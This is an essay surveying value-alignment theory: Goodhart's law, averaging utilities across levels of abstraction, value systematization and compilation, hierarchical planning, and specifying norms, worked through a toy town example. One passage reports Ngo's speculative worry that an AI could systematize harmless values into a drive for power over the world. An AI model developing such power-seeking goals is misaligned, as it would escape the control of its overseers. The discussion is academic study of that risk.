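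Goodhart's law is the more general claim that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies it in a model with no resources, where the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, aiming at the measure does very little harm. But if extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the cases with the highest measured scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) formally defines these different strengths of the effect.

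*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves free. It recommends limiting how hard such systems optimise, since nobody can find the breaking point in advance. This seems a reasonable precaution. But the paper also maintains that nobody can observe how common extreme discrepancies are, and if so, its claim about the default is a judgement rather than a finding.

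### Indifference, unstated preferences and unconsidered questions

The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has definite preferences that the robot's goal omits. A high-level value can also leave a detail open because the person who holds the value doesn't care about that detail or has never thought about it.

Suppose the council has considered whether it matters which of Alice and Bob is ill, and has concluded that it doesn't. Then a utility function that assigns 101 and 011 the same value describes the council's preferences correctly, and an agent that chooses between them on cost does nothing wrong.

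Most councillors would prefer 111 to 110, though, and would say so if anyone asked. They left it out because they were talking about majorities, or because it seemed obvious. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to writing a contract, where people can't put everything they intend into terms that others can carry out. A utility function that is constant on the class is wrong here, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of omission.

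The councillors may have no view on whether it is worse for Carol to be ill every week than for everyone to take turns. The question is hard even to express in the model, because the state for a single week doesn't record who was ill before. If pressed, the councillors will probably come up with an answer, but it might depend on how the question was put. Ruthenis has a similar worry about working out a person's considered values. He suspects that the result could depend on what the person is shown and in what order, and that very different results might be equally legitimate.

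A small bonus can help tell these cases apart. Suppose the council can choose 101, 011, or 011 with a free day at the seaside for everyone. If it is indifferent between 101 and 011, it should choose 011 with the day at the seaside. If it has an unstated preference for 101, it will still choose 101. But if it has never formed a view about the two states, it may hesitate as much with the bonus as without it. Philosophers use small improvements like this to argue that two options can be neither equally good nor ranked. A utility function can't represent such a pair, because it gives each state a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked. Calling the council indifferent is therefore a substantive assumption, even if it seems neutral.

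### Whether the division is part of the value

The formula u(x) = v(f(x)) puts everything evaluative into v and treats f as only a description. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Sara Aronowitz (2024) thinks this is wrong for people. When an agent plans, it divides possible situations and actions into coarse units, which she calls state spaces. Her main example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans meals by asking herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different dinner than asking "spicy or not?" would. According to Aronowitz, Masha still partly values what she has disavowed.

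Aronowitz first considers the opposite view, that a state space merely reflects values located elsewhere. This is plausible for a robot in a hedge maze. Its designer decides what to reward and then chooses the state space that gives the best results for the least computation. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only has to find the way out needs just a floor plan. You could guess each robot's purpose from its state space, but only because the designer chose the state space to suit that purpose.

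Aronowitz argues that in people, the divisions also have other sources. Psychologists have studied how people split what they see into separate events. Almost everyone draws some of the same boundaries, such as the one between indoors and outdoors, but others vary with language. In one study, French speakers, unlike German speakers, tended to mark a new event when a moving object changed direction, a point at which French tends to use a new verb and German doesn't. A person's past can also shape the divisions, as Masha's did. Since current goals don't explain all of these divisions, and the rest are neither random nor meaningless, she concludes that state spaces are part of how people value things.

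The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The experiments concern perception and memory, and Aronowitz acknowledges that she knows of no study that tests whether past values survive in present state spaces. Something can also carry information about a person's values without being one of them, in the way that a scar carries information about an old wound.

Aronowitz's case is better supported by what people do. Hamza wants to help birds and is buying windows. He compares single and double panes and picks double, which are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that visibly coated glass would be much safer, but he doesn't distinguish coated from uncoated glass when he plans. On the usual view, Hamza values birds but has divided the options badly, so he should divide them differently. On Aronowitz's view, he is ambivalent and could resolve this either by changing how he divides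 the options or by caring less about birds. The usual view seems closer to how Hamza would see it, but on both views, what he achieves for birds depends on how he divides the options as well as on his goal.

Goals also influence which concepts people use. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) observes that hungry people tend to sort objects by whether they can eat them, while cold people sort the same objects by whether they produce heat. A council that wants to win a vote has a reason to think in terms of majorities, and once it does, it is less likely to ask whether Carol is always the one who is ill.

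Aronowitz limits her argument to agents that can't evaluate every possibility in full detail. An agent without that limit could assign a value to each of the most detailed possibilities and average those values for any coarser description, so its evaluations wouldn't depend on how it divided up the possibilities. The council could do this for eight states, but not for the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of a hundred atoms.

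## Translating a value to a more abstract level

Alice's mother cares only about Alice, but suppose the only news that reaches her is whether most of the town is well. She can still work out how good the news is. She lists the states in which it would be true, asks how likely each of them is, and averages the values she puts on them. She is following Ruthenis's averaging rule, in which the utility of a high-level state y is

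u′(y) = E[u(x) | f(x) = y] = Σ P(x | y) u(x),

where the sum runs over the low-level states x in the class of y.

Suppose the mother's utility is 1 if Alice is well and 0 if she is ill, and all eight states are equally likely. Alice is well in three of the four states where a majority is well, so "a majority is well" has an expected utility of 3/4 for her mother. "A majority is ill" has an expected utility of 1/4, because Alice is well in only one of those four states, 100. Someone who cares only about Bob gets the same two values, so the two people have the same utility function at level 2 even though they want different things at level 0.

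### Savage and Jeffrey

The rule is standard in decision theory. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world. The agent prefers the act whose consequences have the higher expected utility. Savage also allows gambles whose prizes are other gambles. The value of such a gamble is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. On this view, "a majority is well" works like a lottery ticket with four equally likely prizes, of which three are worth 1 to the mother and one is worth nothing.

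Nobody can describe a decision in full, so Savage wanted criteria for building simplified descriptions, which he called small worlds. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that he thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains this limit with two proverbs that Savage quoted. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. The averaging rule has the same limit, since the mother can average over four states only if she already knows how much she would like each one.

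One of the further assumptions of Savage's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out, is that the agent's acts don't affect how likely the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat her lifespan as a state, because smoking shortens it. She has to use something like her body's susceptibility to smoke instead. In the town, the mayor's medicine affects who is well, so the eight combinations of health can't be states either, but the way each person's body would respond to the medicine could be.

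An outcome must also include everything that bears on its value. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" is too coarse and has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including one that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. The more detail the outcomes contain, the more of these impossible acts the agent has to rank. For Alice's mother, "a majority is well" is too coarse in the same way as "I drink lemonade". She can safely use it as an outcome only if its average value is the same however it comes about.

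The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory in 1965 that avoids these requirements. He treats states, outcomes and acts alike as propositions, meaning sets of possible worlds. If p₁, p₂ and so on are incompatible ways for the proposition p to be true, and between them cover all the ways, then the desirability of p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p).

This is the averaging rule, with "a majority is well" as p and the four states as the pᵢ. The pᵢ need not be ultimate outcomes. The value of each can itself be an average over finer possibilities, so the same kind of number applies at every level. Jeffrey's theory has no finest level, because its mathematics requires that every proposition can be split further, if only by how some coin would land. The theory's characteristic axiom requires that if p and q are incompatible, "p or q" is never better than both or worse than both. The mother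 can't, for instance, rate "a majority is well" above 111.

Under Savage's axioms, an agent's preferences determine its probabilities uniquely. Under Jeffrey's weaker assumptions, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Someone who knew all the mother's preferences might therefore still not know the weights in her averages.

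The philosopher James Joyce later combined the two approaches. The encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* credits him with achieving Savage's aim of working in small worlds, because in his theory an option has the same expected utility however one divides the states.

### How much of the value survives

Something similar holds when the mother moves up the town's levels. At level 1, counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 to her. Of the four states with a healthy majority, three have a count of 2 and one has a count of 3. Averaging again gives

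3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/4,

as before, and the same calculation for the other class gives 1/4. Translating in one step or in two always gives the same result, as long as the agent also carries the probabilities up. If the mother forgot that a count of 2 is three times as likely as a count of 3, she would take the plain average of 2/3 and 1 and get 5/6.

Translating the mother's value does lose some of what matters to her. The variance of a utility function is its average squared distance from its mean, so it measures how much is at stake for the agent in which state occurs. The mother's original utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. After translation, the variance is 1/12 at the level of the count and 1/16 at the level of the majority. The count therefore keeps a third of what was at stake for her, and the majority keeps a quarter. The rest lies in differences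 between states in the same class, which all have the same translated utility. The mayor, for whom a count of k is worth k, loses nothing at the level of the count and a quarter at the level of the majority.

Two equally coarse descriptions can preserve different amounts of a value. "The count is odd" divides the states into two classes of four, just as "a majority is well" does, but Alice is well in exactly half of each class. The mother's translated value is therefore 1/2 whether the count is odd or even. The same is true for anyone who cares only about Bob or only about Carol, so all three agree at this level because none of them still prefers one class to the other.

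The match between the two people who care about Alice and about Bob also depends on the probabilities. Consider again an agent who believes that Alice and Bob are each well 90 per cent of the time and Carol only 20 per cent, independently. If this agent translates a concern for Alice and a concern for Carol to the level of the count, they come out very differently:

| Number well | Value if only Alice matters | Value if only Carol matters |
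|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

When exactly two people are well, they are almost certainly Alice and Bob. Suppose the agent can choose between having exactly two people well and an equal chance of three or none. Concern for Alice favours the first option, which gives her a 0.97 probability of being well, compared with 0.5 under the gamble. Concern for Carol favours the gamble, because her probability is 0.5 under it and only 0.05 under the first option. Ruthenis is therefore right that values about different people become values about one high-level variable, but they can still be different functions of that variable. In the town, they become the same function only if the agent believes that, for any given number of people well, each person is equally likely to be among them.

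At the level of the majority, the difference nearly disappears. Savage shows that the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so with only two states to compare, utility functions can differ only in which state they rank higher and how much that matters relative to the agent's other concerns.

### When the translated value picks the wrong plan

So far the mother has only received news. Choosing between plans is harder. Suppose everyone is ill, so the town is in state 000, and she has four plans to compare. She computed her translated values assuming that all eight states were equally likely.

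| Plan | Resulting state | Original value | Value translated to the count | Value translated to the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure only Alice | 100 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Cure only Bob and Carol | 011 | 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Cure two people chosen by lot | 110, 101 or 011 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Cure everyone | 111 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The plan that cures only Bob and Carol scores 3/4 on the value translated to the majority and 0 on the original. Worse, it scores higher on the translated value than curing only Alice, which is as good as any outcome could be for Alice's mother. The 3/4 was calculated correctly, as the probability that Alice is well when her mother knows that most of the town is well but not how that came about. It doesn't apply here because her mother knows that the plan leaves Alice out.

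For any plan a, the size of the mistake is

E[u | a] − E[u′ | a] = Σ P(y | a) (E[u | y, a] − E[u | y]).

The bracket compares the average utility within a class when the agent follows the plan with the average the agent originally stored. If the two are equal for every class the plan might lead to, the translated value gives the plan its correct expected utility. The plan may still change which states are likely within a class, as long as the average stays the same. For example, the mother doesn't mind if a plan makes 101 more likely than 110.

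The plan that cures two people chosen by lot passes this test at the level of the count, because Alice is as likely as anyone else to be cured. It fails at the level of the majority, because the stored 3/4 includes the case where all three are well, which never happens under this plan.

Ruthenis requires that an agent with simplified values still rank its actions as before, but the averaging rule doesn't guarantee this. If two states in the same class differ in utility, a plan certain to produce the better one should rank above a plan certain to produce the worse one, but the two plans tie under the translated value. So the translation preserves the ranking of all conceivable plans only if the original utility was constant on every class, in which case the agent lost no detail it cared about. Otherwise, Ruthenis's requirement can hold only for a limited range of plans.

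That range may still be large. Suppose the mayor cleans the town's water, which halves everyone's weekly chance of falling ill from 0.1 to 0.05, while an ill person still recovers with probability 0.1. In the long run, each person is then well two-thirds of the time instead of half. The mother's original value for this plan is 2/3, and so is her value translated to the count, because the plan treats everyone alike. Her value translated to the majority is 0.62, which is too low but still above the 0.5 from before the cleanup. Ruthenis has such large-scale plans in mind, such as helping one's friends by improving the whole economy. The rule is most dangerous for plans that single out particular people, or plans chosen because they score well on the translated value.

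Jeffrey's formula fixes this problem by evaluating an act with the desirability of "a majority is well and I carried out this plan", rather than that of "a majority is well" alone. For the plan that cures only Bob and Carol, this desirability is 0. But the mother would then have to work out a new average for every plan, and she stored the 3/4 to avoid that work.

### Whether the abstract value stays a means

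The mother might treat the 3/4 as a convenience and drop it as soon as she hears that a plan leaves Alice ill. Or she might have come to want a healthy majority for its own sake, and go ahead with the plan anyway. These two mothers value all plans identically when the averages within the classes stay the same. Neither an observer nor the mother herself could tell from her choices among such plans which of the two she was, so an abstract value could replace the original long before anyone noticed.

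Ngo's *Value systematization* offers an explanation of why this would happen. He defines value systematization as the process by which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Such an agent weighs simplicity against keeping its existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism, just as scientists weigh simplicity against fit with the data. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This gives them answers in cases where the intuitions gave none, but they have to accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may come to value it only for its effects, and lie whenever lying is useful.

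Ngo's main concern is AI. He thinks an AI system might start with several fairly harmless values, such as curiosity and wanting access to more tools, and systematise them into a desire for power over the world. He grants that the idea is very speculative.

In the comments, Ruthenis asks why an agent would want to make this change to its own values. If it values X, Y and Z and discovers a simpler W that accounts for all three, it can use W for quick calculations and check back on X, Y and Z from time to time. By its own standards, it gains nothing from caring about W instead. A preference for simplicity could lead it to do so, but only if that preference outweighed the values it was simplifying. Ruthenis also remarks that having no values at all would be simplest.

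He proposes that translation plus forgetting explains the same facts. People keep acquiring values throughout their lives, so a translated value that someone stored as a shortcut and uses every day can become something they care about.

Ngo agrees that an agent with a perfect world model would keep its translated goals as means, and that forgetting is probably part of what happens in people. But he thinks it matters more that concrete values are often vague, and that a more abstract concept reshapes them as it makes them precise. For example, many people believe that it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway tram from several people towards one, that it is wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it, and that there is no moral difference between killing with a lever and killing with one's hands. Their existing rules don't resolve the conflict between these beliefs, but systematising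 those rules would.

Ruthenis replies that people do act when their rules conflict, though sometimes after a long hesitation, and that one can model them as adding two utility functions. According to Ngo, this only moves the vagueness into the numbers, because the answer now depends on exactly how strong each function is, which nothing has settled. Another commenter suggests that people could resolve conflicts by adding exceptions to their rules, as chess players do when they refine their rules of thumb and add new ones with experience. This seems a good objection. Exceptions would make values better defined but more complicated, so the need for definite answers doesn't by itself lead to simplicity.

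Ruthenis uses a machine as an example to avoid the complications of human relationships. An agent wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, and later learns what the gear does in the machine as a whole. Ruthenis sees no reason for the agent's value to change, because the agent already understood correctly how the gear moves.

Ngo finds several ways it could. As the gear wears down, the agent may have to decide what counts as the same gear. If it learns about relativity, it will discover that "spinning" and "minutes" depend on the observer's frame of reference. It may also realise that it had cared about the gear for its function, driving the piston, and would be just as happy with a copy. Ngo strengthens this last case by imagining that the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. There may then be no clear line between this gear and another, but "the gear that drives the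 piston" is still easy to define.

Ruthenis sets aside the cases about wear and relativity because they change the agent's model of the gear, which he had assumed was already correct. He compares the piston case to discovering that you had the wrong account number for a friend. You send the money to a different account, but you wanted it to reach your friend all along. If the agent had no such mistake to correct, and only changed its mind when someone asked about swapping the gear, Ruthenis would say it had learned something about its values, because the question led it to a better guess about what they were.

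This last reply weakens his position a little because it allows that an agent may not know which low-level value it has until a higher-level description raises the question. Such an agent has no settled low-level value to translate. Ruthenis's account works best when the concrete value is clear, as with a mother who loves her daughter, while Ngo's works best when it is unclear, as with fairness or honesty.

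The two accounts also lead to different expectations. If people mostly forget, those who have drifted should recognise their old values when reminded, and at least sometimes want them back, whereas if people mostly clarify their concepts, they should regard the new value as what they had meant all along. Neither author has data on this. Ngo observes that people rarely systematise their taste in food, and a commenter cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that grounding morality in harm is most prominent among educated Westerners. Both observations suggest that systematising is partly a learned habit, and they count against the idea that any sufficiently capable mind would do it.

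### Compiling values

Ruthenis's earlier *Value Formation* put forward a theory much closer to Ngo's. He later moved away from it because it assumes a powerful drive to unify one's values, and he no longer thought the drive was needed to explain what people do. The theory is still the more detailed account of how an abstract value could replace the original values.

Value compilation, as Ruthenis describes it, starts with an agent that has many separate habits, each of which responds to some part of the world and recommends an action. The agent also has a general ability to solve problems, which it applies to itself. It watches when each habit is active and works out the habit's goal, meaning which variable the habit tends to control and what value it tends to keep that variable at. Then it looks for something further along the chain of causes that several of these goals control together,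 and concludes that this must have been their purpose.

Suppose a nurse in the town has one habit of keeping Alice well and another of keeping Bob well. Together, the two habits keep a majority well, whatever happens to Carol. If the nurse concludes that their purpose was to keep a majority well, she has compiled them. According to Ruthenis, she then stops caring about the original goals. If Bob's treatment becomes expensive, she can let him fall ill and treat Carol instead. A nurse who had only translated her two concerns would go back to thinking about Bob as soon as a plan singled him out.

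In one of Ruthenis's two examples, someone with an instinctive aversion to murder decides that what she really dislikes is people dying, and is then prepared to kill a serial killer. In the other, a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows decides that he values status, and happily swaps them for yachts and champagne, an exchange that would have made no sense to him as a child. Both infer a purpose from a pattern of behaviour, and both could be wrong. Ruthenis notes that several different final values may fit the same habits. The nurse's habits would also fit caring about everyone under forty, if Carol is older.

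Some values, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma, may stay separate because they never turn out to serve a common purpose. When two compiled values conflict, the agent can sometimes break one into parts and combine those parts differently. Someone whose smoking conflicts with a concern for health might find that they smoked to relax and feel cool, and buy a stylish fidget toy instead.

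The result also depends on the order in which inclinations become active. Ruthenis imagines a person with three equally strong inclinations: they like looking at spiders, like reading about spider biology, and want to run away whenever a spider is near. In a country with few spiders, only the first two are active, and the person compiles them into "I like spiders". After moving to a country full of spiders, they discover the fear. They may revise the value to "I like spiders, but only from a distance", or suppress the fear because it conflicts with something they now consider part of themselves. If all three inclinations had been active from the start, they might have concluded that spiders are neat but frightening.

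Averaging doesn't depend on order in this way, since one step and two steps give the same numbers. It always uses the original utilities, whereas compilation discards them and starts each step from the previous result. Ruthenis thinks that in people, a compiled value also becomes a new habit, which gets the reinforcement that would have maintained the old ones. He is less sure about an AI system whose habits stay fixed after training. It could undo a mistaken compilation and start again from the same habits, so it might reach the same result regardless of order.

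Another difficulty is that people have preferences about the process itself. A spiritual person may refuse to consider a picture of the world without spirits, and someone else may rule out any line of thought that ends with hating their friends. A person may also decide to stop simplifying at a certain point and put up with the remaining conflicts, which is how Ruthenis explains people who live by fixed moral rules. These preferences have an advantage over a liking for spiders, because they influence how everything else is combined.

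Such preferences can apply to plain translation too. Someone may refuse on principle to consider money when deciding whose life to save, or may not want their taste for pizza to influence the future of humanity. If Alice's mother thinks her love for Alice should play no part in decisions about the whole town, applying the averaging rule on her behalf goes against something she values. Ruthenis worries that, because of preferences like these, simulating a person's mind may be the only way to work out their considered values.

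### Inferring unstated values from stated ones

An outsider who wants to know what someone values has to work in the opposite direction, from a few known values to the many unstated ones. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. Most methods for teaching human values to AI systems infer them from behaviour, but people care about far more than their actions can reveal. He argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so a system could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. He proposes doing this with Bayesian models of theory of mind, which attribute beliefs and desires to a person and revise those attributions in response to evidence. He thinks this possibility has been obscured because people are commonly represented by simple utility functions.

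The town example shows what such a method could add. Suppose an observer knows only that a woman wants most of the town to be well, and that getting from a sick majority to a healthy one is worth half a unit to her. This description fits both someone who cares only about Alice and someone who cares only about Bob, and the observer could never tell which she is by watching her make more choices between majorities. But if she also wants the road to Alice's house repaired and Alice's employer to stay in business, concern for Alice explains all three wishes, and the observer can predict that she would object to a plan that cures only Bob and Carol.

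The inference depends on the woman remembering which of her wishes serve which others. If she began by loving Alice and has since come to want a healthy majority for its own sake, an observer who assumes that her values fit together rationally will predict an objection she no longer has. De Font-Reaulx's proposal is therefore most promising for people who have translated their values and remember doing so. For people whose values have drifted, or who compiled them in an unlucky order, the observer would also need to know some of their history.

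## Turning a high-level value into concrete plans

Moving a utility function down a level is easy, since the mayor can score any state by looking up the utility of its count. Choosing what to do is harder, because people describe their actions at a high level too. "Cure two people" sounds like a single action, but from 000, where everyone is ill, the mayor could carry it out in three ways:

| Who gets cured | Resulting state | Is a majority well? | Is Alice well? |
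|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice and Carol | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob and Carol | 011 | 1 | 0 |

"Cure two people" is a specific enough plan for the council, which wants only a majority cured, but not for Alice's mother, because it leaves open whether Alice is one of the two. Either might also discover that the clinic can't cure two people. Researchers in automated planning have worked on both problems for decades, mostly with robots in mind.

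### Refining a plan

A hierarchical planner has primitive actions, which it can execute directly, and high-level actions, which it must first refine into sequences of more concrete actions. *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, by Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, describes a robot that tidies a room. The robot refines "tidy up" into "put this object where it belongs, then go on tidying". It refines the first part into picking the object up and putting it down, and refines those into movements of its base, arm and gripper. Each step leaves something to choose, such as which object to move first or where on the shelf to put it.

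Planning this way saves an enormous amount of work. Wolfe and colleagues estimate that a human life involves about 20 trillion motor commands, yet people commit to "take out the trash" or "run for president" without working out any of those commands in advance.

But a high-level plan can look fine and fail once the details are filled in. In one of their examples, a one-armed robot has to move a cookbook from the counter to the shelf and a remote control from the shelf to the coffee table. A planner that ignores the details treats these as two independent tasks. If it schedules the cookbook first, the book may block the remote control and keep the robot from finishing.

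*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) studies the condition that rules this out. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, for any problem that has a concrete solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one. The planner can then settle the high-level plan first without having to revise it later.

This property can easily fail in the town example. Suppose Bob and Carol need the same rare medicine and the clinic has one dose. If we consider only the number of people cured, "cure everyone" is a way to get a majority, but no concrete plan can carry it out. The goal is still achievable, because curing Alice and Bob would give a majority.

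*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, a longer report by Bacchus and Yang, concedes that practical hierarchies don't often have the downward refinement property and models what happens without it. In the model, every plan at one level has B candidate refinements at the next, and each plan is workable with probability p, independently of the others. The property corresponds to p = 1. If B = 3 and p = 0.5, a plan made three levels above the concrete one leads to a workable concrete plan about 40 per cent of the time. If p = 0.3, this falls to about 11 per cent and shrinks towards zero as levels are added, because each plan then has fewer than one workable refinement on average. In Bacchus and Yang's experiments with two existing planners, abstraction made the search faster only where most abstract plans could be refined. Elsewhere, searching with a hierarchy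 was sometimes slower than searching without one.

More recent work builds the guarantee into the definition of an abstraction. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), a sound abstraction lets an agent plan with high-level actions, then refine and execute them at the low level. A complete abstraction also guarantees that anything the high-level theory allows, including events the agent doesn't cause, can really occur.

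### What an action can reach

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe found a way to commit to a high-level plan early even when the hierarchy contains dead ends. They describe a high-level action by the set of states the agent can reach by refining it. For "cure two people" from state 000, this set is {110, 101, 011}. They call the approach angelic semantics because the agent itself chooses among the refinements in its own interest. An action therefore achieves a goal if at least one state in its set satisfies the goal.

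"Cure two people" is worth 1 to Alice if her mother picks the two people, 2/3 if the mayor draws lots, and 0 if someone who dislikes Alice picks. The set of reachable states is the same in all three cases.

Working out the exact set can take as much effort as planning in full detail, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic set contains every state the action can reach and perhaps some it can't. The pessimistic set contains only states the action can certainly reach, but perhaps not all of them. Suppose the planner knows that the clinic has enough medicine for Bob and Carol but hasn't checked whether it has the different medicine Alice needs. The optimistic set for "cure two people" is {110, 101, 011}, and the pessimistic set is {011}.

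The planner scores the action by the best state in each set. "A majority is well" gets 1 from both sets, while "Alice is well" gets 1 from the optimistic set and 0 from the pessimistic one.

When the two scores agree, the planner can commit. For example, the council will get its majority whichever medicines are in stock. When the scores differ, as they do for Alice's mother, the plan might work, and the planner should investigate further. If Alice's medicine is in stock, the pessimistic score rises to 1, and if it isn't, the optimistic score falls to 0. The planner can also reject some plans without investigating. Someone who wants all three people well can reject "cure two people" immediately, because 111 isn't in the optimistic set.

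According to Wolfe and colleagues, planners that use such sets automatically have the downward refinement property, because they commit to a plan only after proving that some refinement of it succeeds. Their room-tidying planner didn't yet use such sets, so it had to refine every high-level plan down to motor commands to check whether the plan was feasible. It became prohibitively slow with more than about five objects.

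All of this assumes that whoever fills in the details shares the value the plan is meant to serve. This is safe to assume of a robot planning its own movements, but people often hand plans to each other. If Alice's mother asks the mayor to cure two people, and the mayor chooses whom to cure based on cost, she can count only on the worst state the action can reach, which is worth 0 to her even if Alice's medicine is in stock. The council can count on a value of 1 whoever decides. The difference in value between the best and worst states an action can reach therefore measures how much someone has to trust the person who carries it out. The difference is zero when all those states have the same value.

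Plans also differ in cost. In *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, Vega-Brown and Roy (2018) show when a planner can safely discard plans using rough cost estimates. They treat a high-level action as the set of all concrete plans that carry it out, and they put lower and upper bounds on the cost of the cheapest one. Suppose the local nurse could cure two people for between 2 and 4 units, while a specialist from the city would charge at least 6 for the same result. The planner can rule out the specialist without an exact price.

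Vega-Brown and Roy show that two conditions are enough to stop a planner from discarding its best plan in this way. The bounds have to be correct, and every concrete plan that belongs to an action must also belong to at least one of its refinements, so that a plan drops out only when the planner explicitly rejects it. Using abstractions that met these conditions, they found near-optimal routes for a robot that had to open doors by pressing switches, in problems with about 10¹³ states.

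People can easily break the second condition. Hamza wanted to help birds, but he refined "buy safer windows" into a choice between single and double panes, so he never considered coated glass.

### How much a wrong model can cost

An agent that has learned its model from experience will have some of the probabilities wrong. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, prove a limit on how far this can distort the value of a plan. Their agent has a fixed set of skills, each with a condition for starting, a way of acting and a condition for stopping, and it plans with an abstract model of what the skills do. The result is

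|Q(s, o) − Q(s̄, o)| ≤ (√ε_R + γ V_max √ε_T) / (1 − γ).

Here Q(s, o) is the total reward the agent can actually expect if it starts in the detailed state s, uses the skill o and then follows a given policy. Q(s̄, o) is the total the abstract model predicts from the corresponding abstract state s̄. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. V_max is the largest total the agent could get. √ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward of any skill, and √ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next detailed state, summed over all states.

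For example, let γ = 0.9 and V_max = 1, and suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly but its errors in the probabilities add up to 0.01 at each step. The bound is then 0.9 × 1 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.09. The error in the plan's value can be nine times the error at each step because errors accumulate over the steps.

This limits the error in the agent's estimate of any one policy to 0.09. At worst, the agent overrates the policy it picks by 0.09 and underrates the best one by 0.09, so its choice is at most 0.18 worse than the best policy it can state in terms of the abstract model.

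The bound can also be far larger than the actual error. It requires the abstract model to predict the next state in full detail, which a model given only the count of well people does badly. From 110, the town will most likely still be at 110 next week, but this model has to spread the probability evenly over 110, 101 and 011. In the original town, where each person's condition changes with probability 0.1 a week, these errors add up to about 1.07. With the same γ and V_max, the bound comes to 9.6, on a scale where nothing is worth more than 1. Yet an agent that cares only about the count makes no error, because the count is a faithful description.

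Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris demand so much detail because they want to reuse one model for tasks with different rewards.

### Values stated in words

A planner can't check whether a plan is fair until somebody decides what fairness requires in that case, whereas it can check whether a majority is well by counting. If Bob and Carol are both ill and the clinic has one dose, neither the instruction to "be fair" nor the count determines who should get it.

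In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed an account of how people get from a general norm to a decision, and contrasted it with two familiar ones. In the first, people deduce the decision from the norm. For example, "Treat the sickest person first" and "Carol is the sickest" together imply that Carol gets the dose. But deduction works only if the norm already covers the case, and it can't resolve a conflict between two norms. In the second, people balance the considerations on each side and choose the weightier side. This always yields an answer, but it's hard for anyone else to check, and it gives little guidance for the next case.

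Richardson's alternative is specification, in which people keep the norm and make it more definite by spelling out who should do what, to whom, when and by what means. "Be fair with medicine" might become "give scarce medicine to whoever has been ill longest". Anything that satisfies the more definite norm must also satisfy the original, so specifying a norm narrows the set of acts much as refining an action narrows the set of plans.

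"Give scarce medicine by lot" is also a specification of the same norm, and under it a different person might get the dose. Richardson's test is whether, on reflection, the new norm fits with and supports the agent's other norms. This improves on balancing because people can state the new norm, argue about it and apply it again. The test doesn't always settle the choice, because both rules might fit equally well with everything else the town believes. Someone who then prefers one may still be balancing.

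Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, put a similar idea in a form that a program can use. They represent a value as a network of concepts, from general ones at the top to properties the program can check at the bottom. A specific concept can belong under several general ones, as "equal treatment" belongs under both "social justice" and "equality".

The main example comes from uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help. A group of single mothers who used it understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out people who asked for help and never offered any. A community that supported older people rejected this, since the older people mostly needed help and couldn't offer much in return. The community understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

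Even "balanced give and take" needs to be more specific. The program could compare the number of times someone asks for help to the number of times they offer it, or to the number of times others accept their offers. A woman who has asked for help five times, offered it ten times and had two offers accepted does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Osman and d'Inverno keep the general concepts because people need them to reconsider what a value means when circumstances change. This is their reply to the objection that a machine needs only the checkable properties. Their reply seems right, and the general concepts matter for the machine too. A program that had stored only "nobody asks for more help than they offer" would have enforced that rule on the older people, with no record that its purpose was fairness.

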